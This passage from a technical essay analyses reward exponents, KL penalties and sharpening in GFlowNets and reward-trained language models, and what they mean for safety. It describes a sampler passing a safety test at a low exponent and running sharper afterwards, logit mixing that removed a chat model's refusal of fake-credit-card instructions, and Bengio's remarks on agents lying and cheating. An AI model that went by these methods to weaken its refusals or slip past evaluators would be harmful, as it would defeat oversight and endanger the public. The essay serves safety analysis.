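The added term cancels the difference in reference probability, so the new target gives all good outputs equal probability. At λ = 0.001, the bonus for an output a thousand times rarer than z is only 0.007. In Dymetman's five-output example, the three correct outputs would each get a third of the draws, instead of 20, 44 and 36 percent.

In the test with the answers 1 and 2, the model learned to give both about equally often in many MARA runs. The researchers also used MARA to train a small chatbot on ordinary user requests. A reward model not used in training scored its replies at 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.17 for the original model. The MARA replies fell into more distinct types than the original model's, but their meanings were slightly less varied. On molecule design, the number of high-scoring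 molecules rose by 4 to 12 percent, but the increase was often within the variation between runs.

MARA also removes a protection that the ordinary target provides. Suppose a base model answers correctly half the time, and one of its ten correct replies has a probability of one in a billion. Ordinary training with equal rewards would at most double that probability. MARA would raise it to about 10 percent, a 100-million-fold increase. If the reply is rare because it is dangerous in a way the score doesn't measure, MARA makes it as common as the safe correct replies.

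### Restoring proportional sampling

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of common outcomes at its source. Their method, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. A common answer then earns less each time it appears, which offsets how often it appears. If zᵢ is the number the model adjusts to make outcome i more or less likely, training changes it at the rate

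dzᵢ/dt = R(i) − pᵢ · (sum of all rewards)

The change stops when pᵢ equals R(i) divided by the total reward, which is proportional sampling at β = 1 from a uniform base. The formula is also the gradient of Σ R(i) · log pᵢ. This sum has no local maxima below its global maximum, so exact training always converges to this distribution. Further rounds leave the distribution unchanged, so the exponent doesn't grow.

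In practice, the method samples a group of answers and estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in the group. The researchers tested it on problems with many valid solutions and measured the share of those solutions that each trained language model produced. They compared it with GRPO and with FlowRL, a language-model method based on GFlowNets.

| Problem | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
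|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3D structures that match a view from above | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit the observations | 10% | 11% | 61% |

FlowRL is designed to match the reward distribution, but it covered no more solutions than GRPO on two of the three problems. Training a model to match a reward-proportional target therefore doesn't guarantee that it will sample solutions in proportion to their reward.

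On one molecule task, inverse probability scaling found 1,580 molecules above the stricter score threshold, while REINVENT, a standard method, found 418. GX-Chen and colleagues report 1,614 for REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, so the gains in the two papers can't be compared directly.

The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes a related remedy, which is to change the update so that an action stops gaining probability once the model predicts its value correctly. Each action then receives a finite amount of reinforcement, no matter how often the model repeats it.

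Inverse probability scaling works only if answers repeat often enough to estimate their probabilities by counting. If a model writes 16 essays, all 16 will be different, so each will have an estimated probability of one in 16, and dividing by that number leaves their relative rewards unchanged. The developer would first have to decide which essays count as the same answer.

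## Who sets the temperature

A sampler's final exponent depends on more than the training recipe. The reward's designer can sharpen the sampler before training, and operators and users can sharpen it afterward. These effects can multiply. Suppose a designer raises each molecule's score to the fourth power and uses the result as the reward, a trainer sets β = 8, and an operator later triples the exponent. The sampler then has an exponent of 4 × 8 × 3 = 96 on the original score, although nobody chose a number above 8. In the earlier molecule example, that makes a harmful molecule among the twelve best about 19,000 times as likely as in the base distribution.

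### The designer's scale and the trainer's exponent

The designer's part in setting the temperature is easy to miss because it often appears in a separate list of settings. In *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024) raise each task's reward to a fixed power before applying β. The power is 3 for DNA sequences, 5 and 6 for two kinds of molecule, and 8 for RNA. They train an RNA sampler on β from 10 to 50, so the exponent on the original reward runs from 80 to 400.

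In language models, λ usually applies to the raw score, so the designer influences the temperature through the scale of that score. The trainer then picks β or λ, usually by comparing results at several values.

### Networks that take β as an input

An ordinary GFlowNet learns to sample in proportion to R^β for a single exponent β, so a developer who wants a different exponent has to retrain it. A *temperature-conditional GFlowNet* takes β as an input and learns to sample across a range of exponents. Zhang and colleagues built an early example, a scheduler. They proved that if one reward function gradually approaches another, the corresponding flows can also approach each other. A small change in temperature therefore requires only a small change in the flows, which a neural network can plausibly learn.

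The simplest design turns β into a list of numbers and feeds it to the network along with the partly built object. Kim and colleagues found this hard to train, because different exponents call for outputs and corrections of very different sizes. Their alternative, Logit-GFN, gives β a more direct route. For every possible next step the main network produces a raw number, the *logit*, and the sampler converts the logits into probabilities:

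P(s′|s) = exp(a(s, s′)/f(β)) / Σ exp(a(s, s″)/f(β))

Here a(s, s′) is the logit for moving from the unfinished object s to the next stage s′, and the sum runs over all possible next stages. The function f is a small second network that maps β to a positive number. A smaller f(β) makes the sampler choose the next stage with the highest logit more often, and after training, f(β) fell towards zero as β rose.

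Training draws exponents at random from the chosen range and reduces

(log Z(β) + Σ log P_F − β log R(x) − Σ log P_B)²

where P_F and P_B are the forward and backward probabilities of the steps that build x. This is the usual balance between forward and backward flow, with R^β as the reward. The total flow Z also depends on β, so another small network estimates it.

Scaling the logits can't reproduce every exponent exactly. In the two-door example, both doors lead to the same total reward at β = 1, so their logits must be equal. Dividing equal logits by any number leaves them equal, but at β = 2 the sampler should choose the right-hand door about 99 times in 100. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested a combined version that scales the logits and feeds β to the main network.

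They compared the designs on a grid-navigation task small enough that they could calculate the correct distribution. They trained the three conditional networks on exponents between 1 and 3, and trained a separate ordinary GFlowNet for each exponent. The table gives the error in the sampled probabilities, in hundred-thousandths.

| β | Combined version | Logit scaling only | β as an input only | Separate GFlowNet |
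|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

At β = 5, well outside its training range, the combined version had just over a third of the error of a network trained at that exponent. The result was similar on a second grid with more dimensions.

In the biochemical tasks, Kim and colleagues went much further beyond the training range. They trained DNA and RNA samplers on β from 10 to 50 and used them at β up to 5,000. They trained a molecule sampler on β from 5 to 10 and used it at β up to 1,000. The DNA and molecule samplers had learned only from the lower-scoring half of the data, and the RNA sampler from 5,000 random sequences. At high β, Logit-GFN still produced outputs that scored above its training data, while networks trained at a single very high β did worse.

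These tests measured scores and did not check whether the samplers matched their targets. The DNA sampler's highest exponent was 15,000, including the designer's power of 3. At that exponent, a sequence scoring 1 percent below the best should be about 10^65 times less likely than the best one, so an exact sampler would in effect be a maximizer. A network that had collapsed onto a few good sequences could have achieved similar scores.

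Extrapolation can also fail, as it did at β = 78 in the *QGFN* comparison. Kim and colleagues say that their method still needs testing on very large or complex problems.

### Sharpening after the safety test

A temperature-conditional sampler can pass a test at a low exponent and then run at a much higher one without retraining. Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 molecules at β = 32 and looks for the harmful one among the twelve best. The harmful molecule has a 75 percent chance of never appearing. If the operator later enters β = 96, and the network follows its target, that molecule turns up about once in 52 draws. The network's weights stay the same, so checking the model file for alterations would find nothing wrong. The adjustable greediness in *QGFN* creates the same problem.

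An evaluator could instead test the sampler at the highest exponent the operator can enter. This works only if the software enforces a maximum, because a network trained on exponents up to 50 will still accept 5,000.

### Mixing two language models

Operators of language models can change the exponent without a specially designed network. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from two models, the original p₀ and a version p_β tuned with a KL penalty. If tuning reached its exact optimum, then p_β is proportional to p₀ · R^β. Dividing it by p₀ leaves R^β times a constant, so for any multiplier k

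p₀(x) · (p_β(x)/p₀(x))^k is proportional to p₀(x) · R(x)^(kβ)

The operator needs both models but not the reward. Setting k = 0 gives the original model, k = 1 gives the tuned one, and anything above 1 gives a sharper model than the developer trained. (The paper writes λ for k and β for the penalty.)

Calculating this for whole replies is impractical, so the method applies it to each token. The new logits are k times the tuned model's logits plus (1 − k) times the original model's logits. Running both models roughly doubles the time and memory required.

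In the main test, the researchers tuned a summarizing model with a penalty of 0.1 and tried multipliers from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. Another language model judged summaries for 1,000 inputs. The mixed models generally performed much like models retrained at each penalty, even for multipliers above 1, and some of the sharper settings beat the original tuned model.

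Setting k too high produced familiar failures. When asked to rewrite a list of arguments as neutral prose, the model invented content at very low k and did well at k = 2. At k = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray text.

Lowering the exponent can be dangerous too. Liu and colleagues asked a small chat model how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at k = 0, refused at k = 1, and at k = 10 still refused but began to lose coherence. If the reward encourages refusals, weakening it removes a protection, so a limit on sharpening would not by itself prevent misuse.

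Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, tested the same mixing at k = 2 on four chat models, using five measures of quality. The two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better than with ordinary tuning on all five. The two smaller models got worse in nine of ten comparisons, so a multiplier that helps one model can harm another.

The same paper describes a way to build the control into a single model. An added layer produces a second set of logits, and the user sets a number that controls how the two sets are mixed, much like a temperature setting. In one test, 0 gave a model's usual long reasoning and 1 gave the short reasoning it had learned in fine-tuning. The number can also go outside this range. Values below 0 pushed the model away from the fine-tuned behaviour, so it reasoned for longer. The larger of the two models tested also improved by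 nearly 4 percent on average across three mathematics tests.

### Automatic tuners

A program can also choose the exponent, as HedgeTune and SLOP do from a sample of true scores. Mixing logits lets such searches use much less compute, because each new setting no longer requires a training run. Kim and colleagues' program draws a new β for each molecule it explores. On one molecule task, moving gradually towards higher exponents was a more efficient way to find good molecules than drawing exponents evenly from the range.

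People still choose the measure of success and the range of allowed exponents. If they set no upper limit, a tuner will raise the exponent β as long as its measure improves, even when the measure is wrong. A system meant to report Bayesian probabilities should not let a tuner adjust β, since only β = 1 is correct.

### What users of hosted models can change

Companies have traditionally let users set token temperature, top_k and top_p. Top_k restricts each choice to the k most likely tokens, and top_p restricts it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to p. All three act on individual tokens and leave the reward exponent from training unchanged.

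Anthropic has removed even these controls from several recent models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returns an error if a request includes any of the three, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. Users instead choose one of five effort levels, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. Effort isn't a reward exponent either. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the sampling settings and steer the model through the prompt.

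Amazon's cloud service gives users slightly more control over another Anthropic model. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, users must set the token temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, can set top_p only from 0.99 to just under 1, and cannot use top_k. Some older models remain adjustable, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the company's watermark if a user changes any of these three settings.

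Fixing the token temperature at 1 stops users from making the model pick its most likely token every time, but they can still request many replies, score them with their own reward and keep the best. For most users of a hosted model, the number of replies they request is the nearest equivalent to a reward exponent.

### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose any token temperature, draw as many replies as their computers allow, and train the model further on a new reward with no KL penalty.

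Mixing logits is also easier with open weights. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B published both the base model and a version tuned to follow instructions. The ratio of the two models' probabilities acts as a stand-in for the reward, so anyone with both models can sharpen or weaken the tuning without access to the reward model. Releasing only the tuned version would make this harder, but anyone who downloaded it could still retrain it.

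### Rules and records

No law, technical standard or company safety framework seems to limit a reward exponent or KL penalty, or to specifically require developers to disclose one. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document their key design choices and what the model is designed to optimize for, and regulators can request that documentation. This requirement could cover a KL penalty, although the Act doesn't mention one.

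To work out how much protection remains, an evaluator would need to record four things:

- The exponent, including any power in the reward's definition, every stage or round of training that applied the same reward, and the highest value that an operator can set.
- The reward scale, including the highest possible reward, the typical reward under the base, and any rescaling during training.
- The base distribution, meaning the original model and not a reference that moved during training.
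- The number of draws for each output used, and the rule for choosing among them.

The first three determine the largest density ratio of an exact tilted sampler, and the fourth shows how much selection can add. A trained network's output distribution can be more concentrated than its target, so the evaluator would also need to test the network's outputs at the recorded settings.

An incomplete record can be badly misleading. In the example with the designer, trainer and operator, a reader who saw only β = 8 in the record would estimate the chance of drawing the harmful molecule at about 2.3 in a million. With the full exponent of 96 and a user who keeps the best of 100 draws, the chance is about 8.3 percent.

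## Does competition push samplers toward maximization?

If no rule limits the exponent β, competition between developers could push it up. An exact sampler's average log-reward never falls as β rises, so if buyers choose by average score, a developer who sharpens a little more gains customers. The resulting loss of protection mostly affects people other than the developer and its customers.

Suppose a customer pays $900 for a molecule scoring 0.9 and $1,000 for one scoring 1.0, and one of the twelve best molecules in the earlier example is harmful in a way the score doesn't detect. Each time sharpening replaces an ordinary molecule with one of the twelve, the developer earns $100 more, but one in twelve of these replacements is harmful. Sharpening is worthwhile overall only if a harmful molecule causes less than $1,200 of damage. If the developer pays for only a tenth of the damage, sharpening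 is profitable for the developer as long as the damage is below $12,000. If the damage is $6,000, moving to β = 128 earns the developer about $90 more per draw and costs it $45 on average, while everyone else loses about $400.

Rankings strengthen the incentive, because a tiny lead can decide a sale. Raising β from 32 to 64 increases the average score by only 0.001 but makes the harmful molecule 29 times as likely. If buyers always choose the top-scoring sampler, a developer at 64 wins every customer from a rival at 32, who then has a reason to raise β to 65.

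The argument holds only under several conditions. Buyers must judge by average score and have no good way to check true value, or they would leave once sharpening made the product worse. The trained network must also score higher at a higher exponent, which it often doesn't when training becomes unstable. And the seller must avoid paying for most of the harm.

### Two older arguments

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in the forum post "Satisficers want to become maximisers" (2011) that a system told only to do well enough might turn itself into a maximizer, just as it might build one.

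This argument doesn't apply to a sampler that only proposes molecules, because none of its outputs is a plan for changing β and its reward doesn't depend on future values of β. The argument applies better to a sampler that writes plans. Suppose one plan in a million under the base distribution hands the job to a maximizer, and that this plan scores 1.0 while all the others score 0.9. The sampler picks it about once in a million draws at β = 1 and 29 times in a million at β = 32, but 42 percent of the time at β = 128. With scores this close, the sampler is likely to hand over to a maximizer only after someone has sharpened it a great deal. If handing over multiplied the reward by a million, it would happen half the time even at β = 1.

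Gwern Branwen's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) argues that systems that only advise people will lose to systems that act, because of economics more than the systems' own choices. An agent doesn't wait for a person to approve each step, and it can learn faster by choosing its own data and experiments.

That reasoning applies to β better than Armstrong's does, because it doesn't require the system to care about its own settings. A mild sampler also makes people wait. At β = 32, a chemist would have to check about 2,900 molecules to find one of the twelve best, but at β = 128 the first draw is usually one of them. If each check costs money, the sharper sampler is cheaper to use. However, the essay is about whether a system acts on its own, and a system that does can use any β.

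### Bengio on commercial pressure

Yoshua Bengio has made a broader version of the competitive argument. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks* (Goldman, 2026), he said that many leaders of the major AI companies share his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. The article also quotes his explanation, at Davos in 2025, of why the companies invest in AI agents: "That's where they can make the fast buck." He called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible".

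Bengio's later statements give more weight to choice. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he attributes recent misbehaviour by AI agents to the path companies have chosen, and says governance and a different way of training could correct it. He describes a trained agent as an approximate search for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and says larger models trained for longer search better. On that view, a reward-trained agent can move closer to a maximizer as it becomes more capable, even if nobody changes a temperature setting.

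*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio's open letter to researchers, says that chief executives "face real constraints from shareholders, from profit incentives" and from the race they believe they are in. It adds that safety work at these companies sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio rejects the claim that each company or country must get there first. He also uses the letter to recruit for LawZero, an alternative employer that has no shareholders.

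These statements support the premise that competition affects how companies train AI. None of them mentions an exponent or a KL penalty, so the claim that competition raises β is a prediction.

### What the record shows

The public record shows researchers sharpening their systems to get better scores. Published recipes for reasoning models went from a KL penalty of 0.04 to none, and researchers at Mila, the institute that developed GFlowNets, built greedier versions of them. Both groups gave technical reasons for these changes. They judged success by scores, so benchmark pressure is easy to see, but there is no clear sign of commercial pressure on the exponent.

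No published study seems to show a company raising an exponent in response to a rival. To test whether this happens, researchers would need a company's dated settings for several successive models, so they could compare the changes with competitors' releases.

### When buyers test several candidates

Some buyers have a good reason to want less sharpening. Suppose a laboratory can test ten drug candidates. It could test ten variants of one type of molecule that has a 20 percent chance of working, but all ten would succeed or fail together. It could instead test ten unrelated types, each with a 15 percent chance.

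| What the laboratory tests | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| One candidate of the better type | 20% |
| Ten variants of the better type | 20% |
| One candidate of another type | 15% |
| Two unrelated candidates at 15% | 28% |
| Ten unrelated candidates at 15% | 80% |

With two or more tests, the more diverse sampler is more likely to produce at least one success. With ten, the unrelated types would need only a 2.2 percent chance each to match the ten variants. A benchmark that reports the average success rate would still rank the sharper sampler higher, at 20 percent against 15, so a product that works better in the laboratory can score lower on the benchmark.

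Sharper samplers have an advantage when an agent takes a single irreversible action, such as sending a payment, because nobody can try ten and keep the one that worked. A rare harmful output is also hardest to undo in these cases. Autonomous agents take many such actions, so the incentive to sharpen may be strongest where the protection lost by sharpening matters most.

Demand for diversity doesn't necessarily preserve safety either. A buyer who tests ten candidates and keeps the best adds a selection step after the sampler, which also pushes the overall process toward maximization.

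### FlowRL and GFlowRL

If reward matching always lost on benchmarks, competition would eliminate it. Two methods for training reasoning models suggest that it doesn't have to lose.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted a GFlowNet loss to language models. For each question, the model writes eight replies, and an automatic checker scores them. The method converts each score to r̂, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. Training then reduces

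(log Z + (1/L) · log(π(y)/p₀(y)) − β · r̂(y))²

where y is a reply, L is its length in tokens, π is the model in training and p₀ is the original model. A small extra network learns to estimate log Z for each question. Dividing by L keeps long replies from producing enormous corrections. The researchers set β = 15.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GFlowRL* that the extra network made training unstable. In one FlowRL run, the gradient used to correct the model had a size above one million in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL removes the network and instead estimates log Z from the replies already drawn for each question. It also caps the error attributed to any one reply and uses β = 8 on the checker's score.

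The table compares the methods with PPO and GRPO, which maximize reward. The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks, for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The coding figures are for a different 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench. A language model rated the diversity of solutions from 1 to 5.

| Training method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | Coding, 7B | Diversity |
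|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | not reported |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 50.4% | 38.6% | 3.93 |

The averages don't show that the reward-matching methods lost on some benchmarks. On AMC 2023, one of the six benchmarks, the smaller FlowRL model scored 54.5 percent, compared with 64.5 for GRPO. On AIME 2024, PPO beat both reward-matching methods at the larger model size. GFlowRL's advantage also shrank on a much larger and stronger model with 235 billion parameters, where it averaged 83.4 percent, compared with 82.4 for GRPO and 81.3 for the original model. In that test, GFlowRL trained for only 30 steps and GRPO for 100. FlowRL failed to train on that model.

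It is less clear that matching the reward distribution caused the gains. When Liu and colleagues replaced FlowRL's estimate of log Z with random noise, the smaller model's average rose slightly, from 35.6 to 36.2 percent, while the larger model's average fell from 48.4 to 44.7 percent. On an artificial target with three separate clusters, FlowRL's samples were close to uniform and missed the clusters, with or without the noise.

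Diversity doesn't fully explain the gains either. If it did, GFlowRL's lead over GRPO should widen when each model gets many attempts at a problem, but on LiveCodeBench the lead was 5.9 points on an average attempt and 5.7 when any of 16 attempts could count. The gap was larger in a comparison on 408 competitive programming problems. With 16 attempts at each problem, GFlowRL solved 257, while DeepCoder, a model trained from the same base with an improved version of GRPO, solved 151. But in some of the failures the paper shows, DeepCoder never finished writing a program, which is a different problem from a lack of variety.

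### How proportional they still are

At these settings, both targets are far from plain proportional sampling. When half the replies in a group are correct, FlowRL's r̂ is 1 for a correct reply and −1 for a wrong one. At β = 15, even without the division by length, the target would favour a correct reply over an equally likely wrong one by a factor of e^30, or about 10^13. With GFlowRL's β = 8 and a checker that gives 1 or 0, the factor would be about 3,000.

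Dividing by length makes the targets far sharper. Liu and colleagues show that if all replies have the same length L, it multiplies the exponent by L. For replies of 1,000 tokens, GFlowRL's exponent is then 8,000, which corresponds to a KL penalty of λ = 0.000125, close to the 0.0001 used in NVIDIA's recipe for reward-maximizing training. As far as correctness is concerned, the "proportional" method therefore has nearly the same target as a maximizer with a weak KL penalty.

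This may explain why β made so little difference in GFlowRL's tests. In shorter runs of 100 steps, average accuracy was 37.9 percent at β = 1, 38.2 at β = 8 and 36.4 at β = 15. But with 1,000-token replies, β = 1 already means an exponent of 1,000, so the comparison includes no mild sampler, and the 0.3-point gap between β = 1 and β = 8 doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing one. In FlowRL, accuracy rose from 31.3 percent at β = 5 to 35.6 at β = 15, then fell to 35.1 at β = 30. Both methods therefore did best at a middle value of β.

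Some protection remains because the reward has only two levels. At a very high exponent, the exact target is the original model restricted to its correct answers. If the model answers a question correctly 2 percent of the time, no correct reply becomes more than 50 times as likely as before. For a question it gets right once in a million attempts, the limit is a million times as likely.

Dividing by length weakens this cap when replies differ in length. Suppose a model is right 10 percent of the time, and half of its correct replies are 500 tokens long and half are 1,500. Without the division, every correct reply would become ten times as likely. With it, the exact target makes the short ones 2.6 times as likely and the long ones 17 times, so the long replies make up 87 percent of the output. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild, because replies to the same question usually don't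 vary much in length.

These calculations describe targets that training didn't reach. An exact sampler would almost always give the right answer to any question the original model sometimes gets right, but the smaller GFlowRL model averaged only 41 percent. The evaluations also sharpened the output again at the token level, with a token temperature of 0.6 in FlowRL's main tests and a top_p of 0.7 in GFlowRL's settings. FlowRL still beat GRPO at a token temperature of 1, by 34.6 percent to 32.4 percent.

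FlowRL and GFlowRL therefore weaken the claim that competition must eliminate reward matching, but they don't show that a sampler with a mild exponent can win. The versions that did well put nearly all of their target probability on correct answers. They preserve variety among answers with the same score, which gives no protection, beyond the cap set by the original model, against a harmful answer that the checker marks correct.

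### Selling accurate warnings

A guardrail seems to avoid the pressure to maximize reward, because its buyer pays for accurate estimates of harm instead of high-reward outputs. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so nobody has yet observed what buyers will pay for.

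Buyers who track outcomes should prefer β = 1. Suppose a guardrail considers 1,000 actions, each with a true 2 percent chance of causing harm, because a theory with a 2 percent posterior predicts harm and its rival predicts none. With a threshold of 1 percent, the guardrail blocks them all at β = 1. At β = 2, it estimates each action's risk at 0.04 percent and allows them all, so a buyer would expect 0.4 harmful actions but see about 20.

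A buyer who notices only interruptions could prefer the sharpened guardrail, because the accurate one blocks 980 harmless actions to prevent 20 harmful ones, and the harm may fall on someone other than the buyer. A vendor competing to interrupt customers less would gain by sharpening the guardrail's estimates, at least until someone checked them.

Raising the threshold to 3 percent would also let all the actions through, without changing the probabilities. This is simpler and more honest, so companies under commercial pressure may be more likely to loosen guardrails by raising thresholds than by changing exponents. The people harmed would be no better off, but an outside auditor could at least see the estimated risks and the rule applied to them.

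### Public funding

Governments can also pay for safety research that customers don't reward. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to develop a new form of advanced AI. According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will help LawZero expand its research team, open a Berlin office and secure computing infrastructure in Canada. The article also quotes LawZero as saying it is a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures".

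That structure has no shareholders, which removes one reason to chase an average score. But governments have their own aims. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), which named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, describes an alliance meant to deliver "real capability and shared economic benefit". A funder that wants quick results could push for better benchmark scores too, although there is no public sign that either government has done so.

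The money also doesn't change other developers' incentives. A publicly funded guardrail could reduce the harm their sharpened systems cause, but only if they adopt it or a law requires them to. If the companies that deploy the guardrail choose the threshold, LawZero could keep its own probabilities at β = 1 and still have little control over how they are used.
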